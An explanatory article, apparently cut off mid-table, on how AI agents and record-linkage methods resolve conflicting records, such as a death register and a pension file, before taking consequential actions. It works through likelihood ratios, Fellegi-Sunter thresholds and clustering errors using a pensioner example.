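# How acting agents should resolve conflicting records before taking consequential actions

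## Three questions behind every conflict between records

Software agents now do office work that clerks used to do, such as stopping payments, cancelling registrations and changing files. An agent here is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a database search or a payment system, reading the results and choosing its next step. Much of what it reads is records that different organisations made at different times and for different purposes, and these often disagree. For example, one database may list a pensioner as alive and another may list the same person as dead. Statisticians have worked on parts of this problem since the 1940s and 1950s, when they began to link files such as birth and marriage registers, but an agent can now act on the result before any person has looked at it.

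Pensions show why organisations want conflicts between records resolved. The UK government credits a programme of AI, data matching and specialist investigators with preventing over £68 million of wrongful payments across public sector pension schemes. In England, according to the UK government's *National Fraud Initiative Report 2022*, the initiative identified £179.4 million of pension fraud and overpayments between 2022 and 2024 and led to the cancellation of 129,135 travel passes whose holders had died. These totals do not count living pensioners left without income because their payments were wrongly stopped.

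Suppose a pension fund has told its agent to stop payments to members who have died. The fund's payment file lists Jon Marsh of Leeds, born 12 March 1951. A death register lists John Marsh of Bradford, with the same birth date, who died on 3 November. A pharmacy record shows that someone collected the member's prescription on 20 November. Should the agent stop the payments?

### Records and the things they describe

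A record is a stored set of statements that one source made about one entity at one time. The source is whoever made the statements, such as a registrar, a pharmacy or a salesperson filling in a form. The entity is the real person, organisation or thing that the record describes. The Marsh case has three records from three sources, and nobody at the fund yet knows whether they describe one man or two.

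A shared unique identifier, such as a national insurance number present in every file, would immediately settle whether two records describe the same entity. Without one, someone has to compare names, dates and addresses, a process called entity resolution or record linkage. *End-to-End Entity Resolution for Big Data* (2019) describes it as finding the different descriptions of one real-world entity when unique identifiers are not available. The process can produce false matches, which link records of two different entities, and missed matches, which leave two records of the same entity unlinked.

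Merging usually follows linking. Binette and Steorts (2020), in *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution*, call this last stage canonicalization, which means building one representative record out of several and settling any conflicts between them. Companies often call the result a "golden" record. *Autonomous ETL Pipelines for Salesforce M&A Consolidation* (2026), on combining customer databases after a takeover, describes the "survivorship rules" that decide which source supplies each field. After merging, an agent reads a single description, called a merged profile. This is convenient, but a field that reads "deceased" may give no hint that another source listed the person as alive. Finding that out requires provenance, a record of which source made each statement, when, and from what.

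### How statements reach an agent

A language model works only from its training and its context, which is the text it has available when producing its next output. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* lists what the context includes: instructions, tool results, files, message history, notes the agent saved earlier, and summaries from sub-agents. When a long job nearly fills the context, the model may summarise everything so far and continue from the summary.

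A line from the death register and a note that the agent wrote months ago can therefore appear side by side as plain text, though the note may well be out of date. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who once deployed software to an old server. The agent's memory keeps that fact as relevant background, while the current instructions require a new server. In *STALE* (2026), a benchmark of 400 conflicts between old memories and newer facts, recognising that a memory was outdated did not guarantee acting on the newer fact.

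Summaries can also hide a conflict by leaving out one side of it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, planted 73 numerical conflicts in the documents of 11 legal review tasks. Either a single agent read everything, or a lead agent had to delegate the reading to workers and write the report from what they sent back. The workers together found both conflicting figures in 68.7% of cases, against 50.2% for the single agent, but the lead agent's reports flagged fewer of the conflicts (13.2% against 16.2%). The workers had passed on both figures for only 35.2% of the pairs they had read. Delegation did better than the single agent on the same cases when one worker had read both figures (34.2% against 22.5%), but worse when two workers had read one each (10.0% against 18.9%). A worker can summarise its own documents accurately and still omit a figure that conflicts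 with what another worker has read. An agent in the Marsh case could likewise receive the register entry from one worker and never learn of the pharmacy record that another had seen.

### Actions that are hard to take back

A consequential action changes someone's money, rights, health or property, or is hard to undo. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) contrasts a mistaken sentence in a chat, which can be corrected in the next one, with a deleted record, a submitted form or a committed payment, whose effects persist whatever the agent does afterwards. Similarly, ChatGPT agent requests permission before "actions of consequence", according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent*.

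*CASEL* (2026), a method for deciding when an agent should go ahead, sorts actions more finely, into read, reversible, compensable and irreversible. An action's class determines how the agent may proceed. For example, a trial run is never available for an irreversible commitment, and human approval applies to compensable and irreversible actions. Stopping Marsh's pension is compensable at best if he misses his rent in the meantime, even though it looks reversible because the fund can restart the pension and pay the arrears.

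The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) instead defines a "consequential decision" by subject. The decision must bear on a consumer's access to, eligibility for or terms of education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential public services and benefits. The statute takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless litigation delays it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It excludes certain technologies for fraud prevention, including identity verification. Cutting off a pension after a wrong match might fall under that exception in some settings, but it would still be consequential in the ordinary sense because the pensioner would lose the income either way.

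### Likelihood ratios and calibration

A single record rarely proves anything, but it can make a hypothesis more or less probable. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly it does so. It is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

In an invented example, a company has 1,000 customers, 50 of whom moved house in the past year, and it writes to all of them at the addresses they had a year ago. Letters to people who moved come back undelivered 60% of the time, and letters to people who stayed come back 2% of the time, so the likelihood ratio of a returned letter is 60/2, or 30. The company gets back 30 letters from the 50 who moved and 19 from the 950 who stayed, so a returned letter means a move in 30 cases out of 49, or about 61%. Multiplying the prior odds of a move, 1 to 19, by the likelihood ratio of 30 gives the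 same result, 30 to 19. Although a returned letter is strong evidence, acting on it alone would be wrong almost two times in five, because so few customers move.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition of calibration, which is that among all predictions made with confidence p, a fraction p turn out correct. For example, 80% of the statements that a person or program holds with 80% confidence should be true. But calibrated predictions aren't always useful. If 5% of customers have moved, a program that gives every customer a 5% chance of having moved is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone decide which address to check.

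Agents tend to fall short of even this standard. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three ways of getting agents to state their confidence, and under all three the stated confidence was consistently higher than the success rate. The figures still helped to rank cases by risk, but they could not serve as probabilities until someone had corrected them against known outcomes. If an agent reports being 95% sure that Marsh is dead, that figure cannot be used in the calculation above without the same correction.

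### The three questions

Do the records concern the same entity? In the Marsh case, the agent must decide whether the John Marsh in the death register is the fund's member Jon Marsh. The birth dates match, but the towns and the spellings of the first name do not. How much each of these counts has to be calculated. It is easy to underrate the need to ask this question at all. Binette and Steorts cite a count of 15,980 publications by "J. Lee" in one medical database. Documents that look alike pose the same difficulty. In *Era by Eon*, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the simulated systems of an invented company, where one customer had received three renewal offers and signed one. On two questions that required picking the right record from several similar ones, the agents answered correctly in 1 of 84 attempts.

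If the records do concern the same entity, the next question is which value is true. The fund has to ask whether its member died on 3 November, given that the pharmacy record shows a collection seventeen days later. The reliability of each source matters at this stage.

Given what remains uncertain, should the agent act, gather more evidence, or ask? The fund could stop the payments now, look for another record, or ask a staff member to contact Marsh. The answer depends on how much harm each mistake would do as well as on the probabilities, so two organisations with identical records may rightly choose differently. It also depends on the kind of uncertainty that remains. Lin and colleagues propose that an agent ask for clarification when an instruction is ambiguous, retrieve a fact when it is missing, and verify results when they contradict each other. They add that a single confidence score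 cannot show which of these the agent needs to do.

An agent can go wrong by treating these questions as one. Suppose it reasons that death registers are highly reliable, that the register lists a John Marsh as dead, and that the payments should therefore stop. It has answered the second question but skipped the first. The register may be right about a different John Marsh, and its reliability is not evidence that he is the man the fund is paying.

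The questions are distinct, but the same evidence can bear on more than one of them. If the pharmacy record means that the member was alive on 20 November, it is also a reason to think that the register describes someone else. An agent can multiply its confidence in the match by its confidence in the death only if it estimated the second on the assumption that the match is right. Lin and colleagues illustrate the possible error with a single coin toss. If two steps each succeed half the time, an agent that reports 50% confidence in each is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying gives 25%, but the true chance that both succeed is 50% if both need heads, and zero if one needs heads and the other tails.

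### Why records disagree

Li, Dong and colleagues (2015) collected stock and flight data from dozens of websites in 2011 for *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* and found more than one value for 70% of the items. They checked 25 items by hand in each field to see why. For stocks, 46% of the inconsistency came from different meanings of the same term, 34% from stale data and 6% from confusion about which company a symbol stood for. For flights, 56% seemed to be plain error. The samples are small, but they make any single rule for settling conflicts hard to defend, because the causes call for different treatment.

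Falsely matched records describe different things, so there is no conflict to settle. After Sybase left the stock market, a few websites attached its old symbol to another firm, and the trading volumes listed under that symbol then differed wildly. The remedy is to undo the link. Choosing the more trustworthy volume would be meaningless, and averaging the two would be worse.

Records made at different dates may each have been correct at the time, as with a member's old and new addresses. The agent has to work out which date matters for its decision and find the value that was correct then. Weighing sources by their general reliability works poorly for these conflicts. *Truth Discovery to Resolve Object Conflicts in Linked Data* (2015) compared four methods, all of which were least accurate on out-of-date values, and concluded that such conflicts need extra information.

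Definitions differ more often than people expect. Some of the flight websites gave the take-off time as the departure time, while most gave the time the plane left the gate. Both were right, so an agent should use the definition its decision requires and convert or discard times that follow another.

To fix an entry error, an agent has to return to the original evidence and correct the record where the error began. Li and colleagues found one website reporting 76 billion where most had 76 million. Forms can introduce subtler errors. In the company that Gruenbaum and colleagues simulated, a salesperson chose "timing" from a fixed list to explain a lost sale, but on a recorded call the customer had blamed a service outage. Nothing in the sales system looked wrong, so an agent could correct the entry only by checking the call.

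Deliberate falsification defeats the ordinary checks because the person responsible wants the records to look sound. A relative living on a dead member's pension might sign the fund's yearly proof-of-life form in the member's name. Three more documents based on that form would add no evidence that the member is alive. The fund needs evidence from a source the relative cannot influence, and then probably an investigator.

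Some records conflict because the people who made them disagree. Two doctors may examine the same member on the same day and differ on whether he is fit to work. Neither has made a clerical mistake, and another database search will not settle the question. The agent should keep both opinions on file and leave the decision to whoever has authority to make it. The Colorado statute reflects this difference by giving consumers a right to have factually incorrect data corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores.

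Language models respond better to conflicting sources when they are told why the sources disagree. In *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), Cattan and colleagues had experts label the reason for disagreement among the search results for 458 queries. Models that received the correct label responded appropriately about 24 percentage points more often. But models often choose the wrong label when they have to work it out themselves. In *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026), Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues tested eleven specialised classifiers on the same task. These were right 50% to 67% of the time, and the best general model was right 70% of the time. These results provide little evidence about misinformation and false matches, two of the causes that matter most to a pension fund, because only five of the 458 queries involved misinformation and the labelling scheme has no separate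 class for false matches.

The Marsh records could conflict for several reasons. There may be two men with the same birthday. The registrar may have typed the wrong date of death. The member may be dead, and a neighbour who didn't know may have picked up his standing prescription. In that case both records are accurate, because "collected" doesn't mean that the patient came in himself. Or a relative may have collected it to keep the pension coming. Asking the pharmacy who came in on 20 November would help with the last two possibilities. If nobody remembers, the fund can still ask the registrar and try Marsh's own telephone number.

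## Are two records about the same person?

To decide whether the fund's Jon Marsh is the John Marsh in the death register, a statistician would compare the two records field by field, weigh each agreement or disagreement, and combine the results. The method dates from the 1950s, and much linkage software still uses it.

### How much an agreement counts

Newcombe, Kennedy and colleagues (1959), in *Automatic Linkage of Vital Records*, used a computer to link births in British Columbia to the parents' marriages. They had 34,138 births from 1955 and 114,471 marriages from 1946 to 1955, with no shared identifier. Among live births, about 10% of the true pairs disagreed somewhere, for example in the spelling of a surname, so a rule requiring complete agreement would have missed them.

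They gave each agreement and disagreement a weight instead. If both records list a husband and wife born in British Columbia, the agreement counts for little, because many couples in the province fit that description. If both list a husband born in Switzerland and a wife born in New Zealand, it counts for a lot, because two unrelated couples would hardly ever share those birthplaces.

The weight depends on two probabilities, which statisticians now call m and u. m is the chance that a field agrees when the two records describe the same person, and u is the chance that it agrees when they describe different people. *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, part of the guide to the UK Ministry of Justice's free linkage program Splink, describes m as largely a measure of data quality and u as a measure of coincidence. m is below 1 because people move, change their names when they marry, and make typing errors,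 while u is above 0 because strangers can share names and birthdays.

The likelihood ratio is m/u when a field agrees and (1 − m)/(1 − u) when it disagrees. Newcombe and colleagues used the base-2 logarithm of this ratio as the field's weight, so that the computer could add weights instead of multiplying ratios. The total for a pair is the sum of the weights over all fields. Each unit of weight doubles the odds that the records match, so ten units multiply the odds by about 1,000.

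A field's agreement and disagreement weights can differ greatly in size. Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistic linking to enhance deterministic algorithms and reduce linkage errors*, linked English hospital admissions using an m of 0.68 and a u of 0.00001 for postcode. Agreement on postcode therefore adds about 16 units, while disagreement subtracts only 1.6, because records of the same patient often have different postcodes. For sex, with an m of 0.9 and a u of 0.5, agreement adds 0.8 and disagreement subtracts 2.3.

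Names can also agree in part, and linkage programs usually score how similar two spellings are. These scores can mislead. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, notes that "Robert" and "Roberta" score 0.97 on a commonly used scale, though they are probably different people, while "Robert" and "Bob" score only 0.50. A program can treat a near-match as a separate outcome with its own m and u. It can also give more weight to a match on a rare surname like "Marsh" than on a common one like "Smith".

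### The calculation for Marsh

The calculation starts with the odds, before anyone compares the two records, that they are about the same person. Suppose there is a 3% chance that the member has died, and the register has 600,000 entries. If he has died, any of them could be his, so the chance that this particular entry is his is 3% divided by 600,000, or 5 in 100 million. The table uses invented values of m and u to show how each comparison changes the odds.

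| Comparison | Chance if same man | Chance if different men | Likelihood ratio | Weight | Odds so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | −24.3 | 1 to 20 million |
| Surnames agree | 95% | 1 in 5,000 | 4,750 | +12.2 | 1 to 4,200 |
| First names nearly agree | 6% | 2% | 3 | +1.6 | 1 to 1,400 |
| Birth dates agree | 97% | 1 in 25,000 | 24,250 | +14.6 | 17 to 1 |
| Towns differ | 15% | nearly 100% | 0.15 | −2.7 | 2.6 to 1 |

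The weights add up to 1.4, so the odds that the records match are 2 to the power 1.4, or about 2.6 to 1. That is a probability of 2.6/3.6, or about 0.72. There is more than a one in four chance that the register entry belongs to another man, even before the fund considers the pharmacy record.

A fund that checks 100,000 members against 600,000 entries compares 60 billion pairs of records. On the figures above, two strangers share both a surname and a birth date once in 125 million pairs, so about 480 pairs will match on both fields by coincidence. If 3,000 of the members have died, about 2,760 of them will match their own entries on both fields. About 15% of all these matches are therefore false, which is probably more than most people would expect if they saw only one matching pair.

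The size of the register matters as much as the details in the two records. If the register had 6,000 entries and were just as likely to contain the member's death, the same evidence would give odds of about 259 to 1, or a probability above 99%. Newcombe and colleagues wrote that false matches would tend to grow in direct proportion to the size of the marriage file.

Tests can hide the problem if every record has a match. Dasanaike took North Carolina voters who had changed address and searched for them among one million voters, using only name and birth year. In the basic version of the test, every voter was in the larger file, so choosing the best candidate was usually right. Every method, including Splink, linked nearly all of them correctly. But about 97% of the fund's members are not in the register, and for them the best candidate is always wrong. A second version of the test came closer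 to the fund's situation by removing the true match for one voter in five.

### Two thresholds and a zone between them

Adding up weights ranks the pairs, but someone still has to decide where to stop linking. *A Theory for Record Linkage* (Fellegi and Sunter, 1969) proposed two thresholds. The program links pairs above the upper threshold and rejects pairs below the lower one. Pairs in between are "possible links" and go to clerical review, where a person examines the records and decides.

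Review is expensive, so Fellegi and Sunter looked for the rule that would need the least of it. An organisation first fixes two error rates, the share of non-matching pairs that the program links and the share of matching pairs that it rejects. Fellegi and Sunter proved that no rule with these error rates leaves a smaller share of pairs undecided than the one that ranks every pattern of agreement by its likelihood ratio and cuts the ranking at two thresholds. Meeting the chosen rates exactly may require a random decision when a pattern falls right on a threshold. If the organisation tolerates enough error, the thresholds meet and no pairs go to review.

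The result holds no matter how rare matches are, because the proof treats matching and non-matching pairs separately. For the same reason, a low error rate in the theorem's sense doesn't guarantee that most links are right. If the fund allows the program to link one non-matching pair in a million, 60 billion pairs could produce about 60,000 false matches, while only 3,000 members have died. To know how many of its links are correct, the fund has to include the prior odds, as the Marsh calculation does.

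The theorem also assumes that the fields to compare and the probability of each pattern of agreement are already known. It doesn't provide a way to choose the error rates. Fellegi and Sunter note that the problem would be different if the aim were to minimise the overall chance of error or a general measure of loss. A pension fund that considers it worse to stop a living member's pension than to keep paying a dead member would need to set its thresholds to reflect that.

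Marsh's total of 1.4 falls between any sensible thresholds. When Newcombe and colleagues checked their own links, they went back to the original registration forms and compared the full first names for every pair with a total between −10 and +10, meaning odds below about 1,000 to 1 in either direction. Adding the couple's ages to the comparison cut the number of pairs in this range by two thirds and reduced false matches from 26 to 4 in a sample of 2,174 links. For an uncertain pair, comparing one more field can therefore help more than choosing a better threshold.

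Some users would prefer not to have a middle zone, and *Fast Bayesian Record Linkage With Record-Specific Disagreement Parameters* (2020) describes leaving pairs unclassified as often undesirable. Wanting every pair classified is understandable when a researcher needs a finished data set, but it is less justified when the next step is to stop someone's income.

### Estimating m and u without known matches

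The calculation needs values for m and u, but an organisation rarely has a list of known matching pairs. Fellegi and Sunter suggested estimating the values from the files being compared. If a program compares three independent fields, it can count how often each field agrees, how often each pair of fields agrees at once, and how often all three do. These counts give seven equations for seven unknowns: m and u for each field, and the number of matches.

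Expectation-maximisation has since become the standard method, according to *Scaling Bayesian Probabilistic Record Linkage with Post-Hoc Blocking* (2019). The program starts with rough guesses for m, u and the overall share of matches, and uses them to calculate a match probability for every pair. It then treats those probabilities as fractional matches and recalculates m and u. It repeats the two steps until the values stop changing.

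Suppose four pairs have match probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, and the towns agree in the pairs with 0.9 and 0.2. The probabilities add up to 2, so the program treats the four pairs as containing two matches and two non-matches. The pairs with agreeing towns account for 1.1 of the two matches, so the new m for town is 1.1/2, or 0.55. They also account for 0.9 of the two non-matches, so the new u is 0.45. The program uses these values to recalculate all four match probabilities, then uses the new probabilities to update m and u again.

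The program can do this without being told which pairs match, because it uses how often fields agree together. If two records belong to different people, sharing a surname should not make them more likely to share a birth date. When more pairs agree on both fields than coincidence would produce, the program attributes the excess to real matches.

In the example run in Splink's *Estimating model parameters*, the program compared only pairs of records that already agreed on first name and surname. Its estimate of m for birth date fell by 0.53 in the first round, and by the second round no value changed by more than about 0.03. The run could not estimate m for the names because every pair agreed on them. Those values have to come from another run that selects pairs differently.

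To save time, a program compares only records that share something, such as a phonetic code for the surname. This is known as blocking. Without it, Fellegi and Sunter note, two files of 100,000 records each would produce 10 billion pairs to compare. But blocking rejects all other pairs without comparing them, so it can miss true matches. Newcombe and colleagues found that spelling differences had changed the phonetic codes and hidden the match in about 1.6% of their true pairs.

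Blocking also raises the share of matches among the remaining pairs, which improves the estimates. Practitioners had long expected poor estimates when fewer than about 5% of pairs matched. Simulations in *Revisiting the probabilistic method of record linkage* (2019) showed that the method can work with a much smaller share, provided that the analyst already knows the share and the fields are independent. The fund could roughly estimate the share from its members' ages, but it is harder to ensure that the fields are independent.

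### Twins, relatives and other fields that agree together

Adding the weights is correct only if the fields are independent, both among matching pairs and among non-matching pairs. An error in a person's name must not make an error in the address more likely, and two strangers who share a surname must be no more likely than others to share an address. Fellegi and Sunter introduced this assumption to make the calculation practical, but their theorem about the two thresholds doesn't need it.

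Suppose the Marsh records also listed postcodes, and a program gave differing postcodes a likelihood ratio of 0.15, as it did for differing towns. The odds would fall from 2.6 to 0.39, and the probability from 0.72 to 0.28. But a man who has moved from Leeds to Bradford will nearly always have a new postcode too, so the postcodes add almost no evidence, and the program would have counted one move twice. Splink's *Fast probabilistic data linkage at scale* warns about this problem with city and postcode, and with first name and gender. To avoid it, Fellegi and Sunter group related fields, such as all the parts of an address, and give each group a single weight.

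Relatives' records are harder to tell apart because they agree for a reason other than chance. Twins share a surname and a birth date, and as children they usually share an address. Campbell and Young (2024), in *Identifying a Birth Cohort of Twins from Linked Data*, report that administrative databases often attribute both twins' life events to one person. Newcombe and colleagues met a similar problem when two brothers had married two sisters, so both couples had the same pair of surnames.

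If Jon Marsh had a twin brother, the surname and birth date would not help determine which of the two had died. The table above gives those two fields a combined likelihood ratio of 115 million, but for a twin the correct figure is close to 1. Only the first name, the address or an identifier could distinguish the brothers. In the hospital data, Hagger-Johnson and colleagues found that only the NHS number and the hospital's own patient number could distinguish twins. When two records had different NHS numbers, the researchers required a higher total weight to link them, and did not link them at all if either record indicated a multiple birth.

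Relatives can also distort the estimates of m and u. Expectation-maximisation assumes that when fields agree together unusually often, the records match. In a file full of families, surnames and addresses agree together because relatives live together. The program may then treat household members as partial matches and give too much weight to the fields they share.

The harm from violating the independence assumption depends on how much other information the records contain. Fellegi and Sunter believed their method would withstand such violations if the files held enough identifying information. Results on ordinary administrative records broadly support them, but the method can fail badly elsewhere. *CVPL* (2026) applied it to tables that had been altered to protect privacy while preserving the correlations between fields. The method linked 93% of the records, but only 13% of the links were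 correct.

### Fixed rules, probabilities and current practice

Many organisations still match records by fixed rules. The strictest rule links two records only if every shared field agrees, and a looser one allows a set number of disagreements. Binette and Steorts describe a Georgia law that required voter registrations to match other official records exactly, so a typing error could put a registration on hold. The weakness of looser rules is that they count fields without weighing them. The Statistical Society of Canada explains that such a rule gives no way to choose between two candidates that agree on the same number of fields, even if one agrees on birth date and the other only on sex.

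The English health service links records using a sequence of rules, set out in NHS Digital's *Technical details of the data linkage algorithm*. The first step looks for a patient with the same NHS number and birth date, which is enough to match more than 99% of recent hospital records. For difficult records from other sources, a later step scores each candidate from 0 to 100 by averaging the similarity of names, birth date, sex and postcode. In one of the guide's examples, "Jon Smith-Jones" and "James Smith" have the same birth date, sex and postcode and score 88, though they could easily be twin brothers. Averaging gives sex as much influence as birth date, even though half of all strangers share a sex and hardly any share a birth date.

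If the two best candidates score within five points of each other, the same program rejects both and returns an error code. This protects against choosing the wrong one of two similar people when both are in the file, but it doesn't help when the right person is missing from the file and only one stranger resembles him, as may have happened to Marsh.

Hagger-Johnson and colleagues measured the errors of an older set of fixed rules on 417,259 hospital admissions between 1998 and 2015. The rules missed 2.3% of true matches overall, but the rate fell from 8.6% in the earliest years to 0.4% in the latest, after NHS numbers had become nearly universal. By the study's measure, about 0.5% of links were false. Missed matches were more common among ethnic minorities, foreign patients and people of no fixed abode, so the overall rate understates how often the rules missed matches for these groups.

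Adding a probabilistic step reduced missed matches in every patient group. The fixed rules had split the admissions among 181,395 patients, and the extra step reduced this to 176,990, close to the best estimate of 175,773. That estimate came from a fuller version of the same probabilistic method, with manual review, so the comparison may favour the method somewhat. The researchers chose a single threshold of 21.5 for the extra step after looking at the pairs that various thresholds would link, and left all pairs below it unlinked.

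NHS England has since tested Splink against its own fixed rules. *Probabilistic Linkage Pipeline Improving Linkage Quality and Explainability in Healthcare* (Laidler, Imaz Blanco and Balasubramanian, 2025) reports that Splink improved linkage quality by up to 19%, but calls the result preliminary and does not define the measure. Clerks reviewed the records on which the two methods disagreed. This is a sensible use of their time, but it cannot reveal errors that both methods make.

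The most demanding recent test, for the German census planned for 2031, is Schnell and Weiand's *The Illusion of an Automated German Census* (2026). They used the linkage program Splink to link simulated registers to an artificial population of 80 million under 1,458 sets of conditions. With no shared identifier and only names, full birth date and sex to compare, Splink missed between 3.8% and 9.2% of true matches on average, depending on how many errors the registers contained. Adding place of birth reduced this to between 0.9% and 3.2%. Schnell and Weiand had set the program to avoid false matches, so these made up no more than 0.07% of links, but many uncertain pairs became missed matches.

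In a census, even a small percentage of missed matches can involve many people. A register covering half the population could produce 450,630 missed matches at a middling error rate, even if the register was up to date and free of duplicates and 90% of records had a correct shared identifier. Schnell and Weiand estimate that reviewing about 450,000 cases at 15 minutes each would take 66 people a year, and the census would use several registers. They had to assume the error rates because the German authorities publish little about the quality of their registers, but they think their assumptions are more likely to understate the difficulty than to exaggerate it.

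Organisations often reduce the middle zone or drop it. According to its *Splink Master Record*, the Ministry of Justice uses Splink to link people's records across courts, prisons and probation. The program usually links any pair above a threshold automatically, but in some uses it shows staff a list of possible matches and they decide. The department also warns that clerks cannot be sure whether two records match, and that their answers vary from person to person. Error rates based on those answers are therefore only a rough guide.

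Some newer systems add absolute rules to a statistical or machine-learning matcher. Pavani, Aluri and colleagues (2026), in *Entity Resolution in Practice*, required more confidence when two records had few fields in common, and vetoed a link when certain fields disagreed, however high the score. On a set of restaurant records, the vetoes raised purity, a measure of how well the groups keep different entities apart, from 53% to 84%. A different telephone number is a good reason to treat two restaurants as separate, but a veto works only for a field that seldom changes or contains errors. A veto on differing towns would prevent the fund from recognising the death of a member who had moved.

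Different matching methods give different answers for the Marsh records. Exact matching would reject the pair because the first names and towns differ. A rule requiring the same surname, the same birth date and first names that sound alike would link them, because John and Jon have the same phonetic code. The fund's agent could not tell from either result that the match was doubtful. A probabilistic program can leave the agent with the same problem if it passes on only its decision. With a threshold of 0.7, the agent would see "matched" both for Marsh and for a pair at 0.999. The fund should give the agent the probability and the weight of each field, and have a person review a pair at 0.72.

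## What happens when matched records are merged

A matching program scores records two at a time, but the fund needs to know which records, across all its sources, belong to each member. Most programs combine pairs into groups by transitive closure. If record A matches B and B matches C, all three go into one group, whether or not A matches C. *Probabilistic linkage with graphs* (Lauren, White and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the traditional approach, which Splink also uses.

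Transitive closure, which merges records connected by a chain of matches, often helps. If a member joins the fund as Ann Hill of Leeds, becomes Ann Cole when she marries, and later moves to York, her first and last records share little except a first name and a birth date. The record from just after the wedding, for Ann Cole of Leeds, matches both and connects them. This reasoning is sound if every match is certain, but when matches are only probable, a chain can connect the records of two different people.

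### How one record can join two people

Suppose the fund's telephone log has an entry for a "J. Marsh" who gave his birth date but no town.

| Record | Name | Birth date | Town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pension file | Jon Marsh | 12 March 1951 | Leeds |
| Telephone log | J. Marsh | 12 March 1951 | none |
| Death register | John Marsh | 12 March 1951 | Bradford |

The caller is almost certainly the fund's Jon Marsh. Assuming he is one of its 100,000 members, and the initial counts for as much as the near-match between "Jon" and "John" did earlier, the odds are about 3,500 to 1. But the log entry also matches the death register. Surname, first name and birth date bring the odds to 17 to 1, as before, and the log has no town that would lower them. Those odds are a probability of 0.94, while the pension file and the register match directly with a probability of only 0.72.

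With a threshold of 0.9, the program rejects the direct link between the member and the dead man but accepts both links through the log. Transitive closure then puts all three records in one group. The probability of 0.94 was right for those two records alone. But if the caller was Jon Marsh of Leeds, the fund knows his town, and the probability that he is the man in the register falls back to 0.72.

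The log entry is a bridge record. It has so few fields that little in it can conflict with another record. Pavani and colleagues describe two restaurants called Sakura Sushi, one in Portland and one in Seattle. A listing with only the name matched the first at 0.91 and the second at 0.88. The program never compared the two full records, which have different telephone numbers and addresses, so transitive closure merged them.

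The risk grows with the size of the file, because a file with more people has more coincidental matches, and a single link is enough to join two groups of records.

### Other ways to form groups

Centre-based clustering avoids chains by choosing one record as the centre of each group and admitting only records that match it directly. If the pension file is the centre, the log entry joins the group and the register entry stays out. Ann Cole's York record also stays out of the group around her first record, so the method would treat her as two people.

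Pavani and colleagues compared the two approaches using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of links that are correct with the share of true links found. On Cora, a set of 1,879 bibliographic records describing 182 publications, transitive closure scored 0.89, while a centre-based method scored 0.32 because it split many groups. On 193,750 music records, transitive closure reduced the score from 0.54 to zero because common values chained unrelated records into enormous groups.

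They suggest that transitive closure is safe if more than 90% of the initial links are correct, but their results don't quite support this. On a set of geographical settlements, 99% of the links were correct under the centre-based method, compared with only 72% after transitive closure.

Their preferred method, verified merge, starts from centre-based groups. Before joining two groups, the program compares up to three records from each with up to three from the other, and one failed comparison blocks the merge. In the Marsh case, the program would have to compare the pension file directly with the register, and the 0.72 would keep them apart. Verified merge had or tied for the best score on four of six datasets. It did worse than the centre-based method on the music records, where only about half of the links were correct at the start.

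Some methods borrowed from network analysis use all the links around a record. Two dense groups joined by a single weak link are probably two people, so these methods tend to separate them. Lauren and colleagues tested eleven methods on three simulated datasets and on 6.9 million records from South Africa's national HIV laboratory data. The best reduced linkage error by up to 66% compared with transitive closure, and by 37% on the HIV data. Most of the gain came from finding missed matches. On the HIV data, the best method reduced the rate of missed matches by 58% but the share of false links by only 17.5%. These methods also accept weaker links in small groups, so they might not separate three Marsh records.

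Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Graph Refinement and Label Propagation with LLMs for Cost-Effective Entity Resolution*, treat a chain of matches as evidence, not proof, that records refer to the same entity. Each record's neighbours make some groupings more probable than others. To limit costs, the program uses a language model only for the hard cases.

Swoosh algorithms merge two matching records as soon as they find them, then compare the merged record with all the others. This can find matches that neither original would have produced, because one record may supply a telephone number and the other an address. Merging can also spread an error. If a program wrongly merges Jon Marsh with the man from Bradford, the merged record lists both towns. The next Bradford record then agrees with it on town, though it would have disagreed with Jon Marsh's original record. The faster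 Swoosh algorithms assume that a merged record matches everything either original matched, so merging can add matches but never remove one.

### What the merged profile leaves out

Suppose the fund uses a lower threshold and merges the pension file with the register entry. The agent then reads a profile that gives the status as "deceased" but omits the 0.72 and the difference between the towns.

Merging records can hide uncertainty about whether they belong together, and that uncertainty grows with each additional link. If a profile depends on five links, each 95% likely to be right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is about 77%. *Generic Entity Resolution with Data Confidences* (Menestrina, Benjelloun and Garcia-Molina, 2006) studies how to carry numerical confidences through successive merges.

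### Language models accept more as a profile grows

Many newer systems use a language model to match records. They show the model the records already in a group and ask whether a new record belongs with them. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar* that the model's answer depends on how many records the group already has, an effect they call profile accretion.

Han and colleagues used French public procurement notices from 2010 to 2020, in which the same company can appear under many names and addresses. Most suppliers have an official number, the SIREN, that identifies the legal entity. Han and colleagues hid this number from the models and used it to check the models' answers. They chose the 266 companies with at least 17 separate records. For each company, they used 16 records as verified members of its profile and a seventeenth as a genuine new record.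 They also added two impostors, which were records of other companies with similar names.

Each open model saw the same new record alongside a profile of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 verified members and answered yes or no. Only the profile size changed. The two Claude models answered for 100 of the companies, chosen at random, with profiles of 1, 4 or 16 members.

| Model | Impostors accepted, 1 member | Impostors accepted, 16 members | Genuine records accepted, 1 member | Genuine records accepted, 16 members |
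|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.8% | 25.0% | 22.6% | 58.6% |
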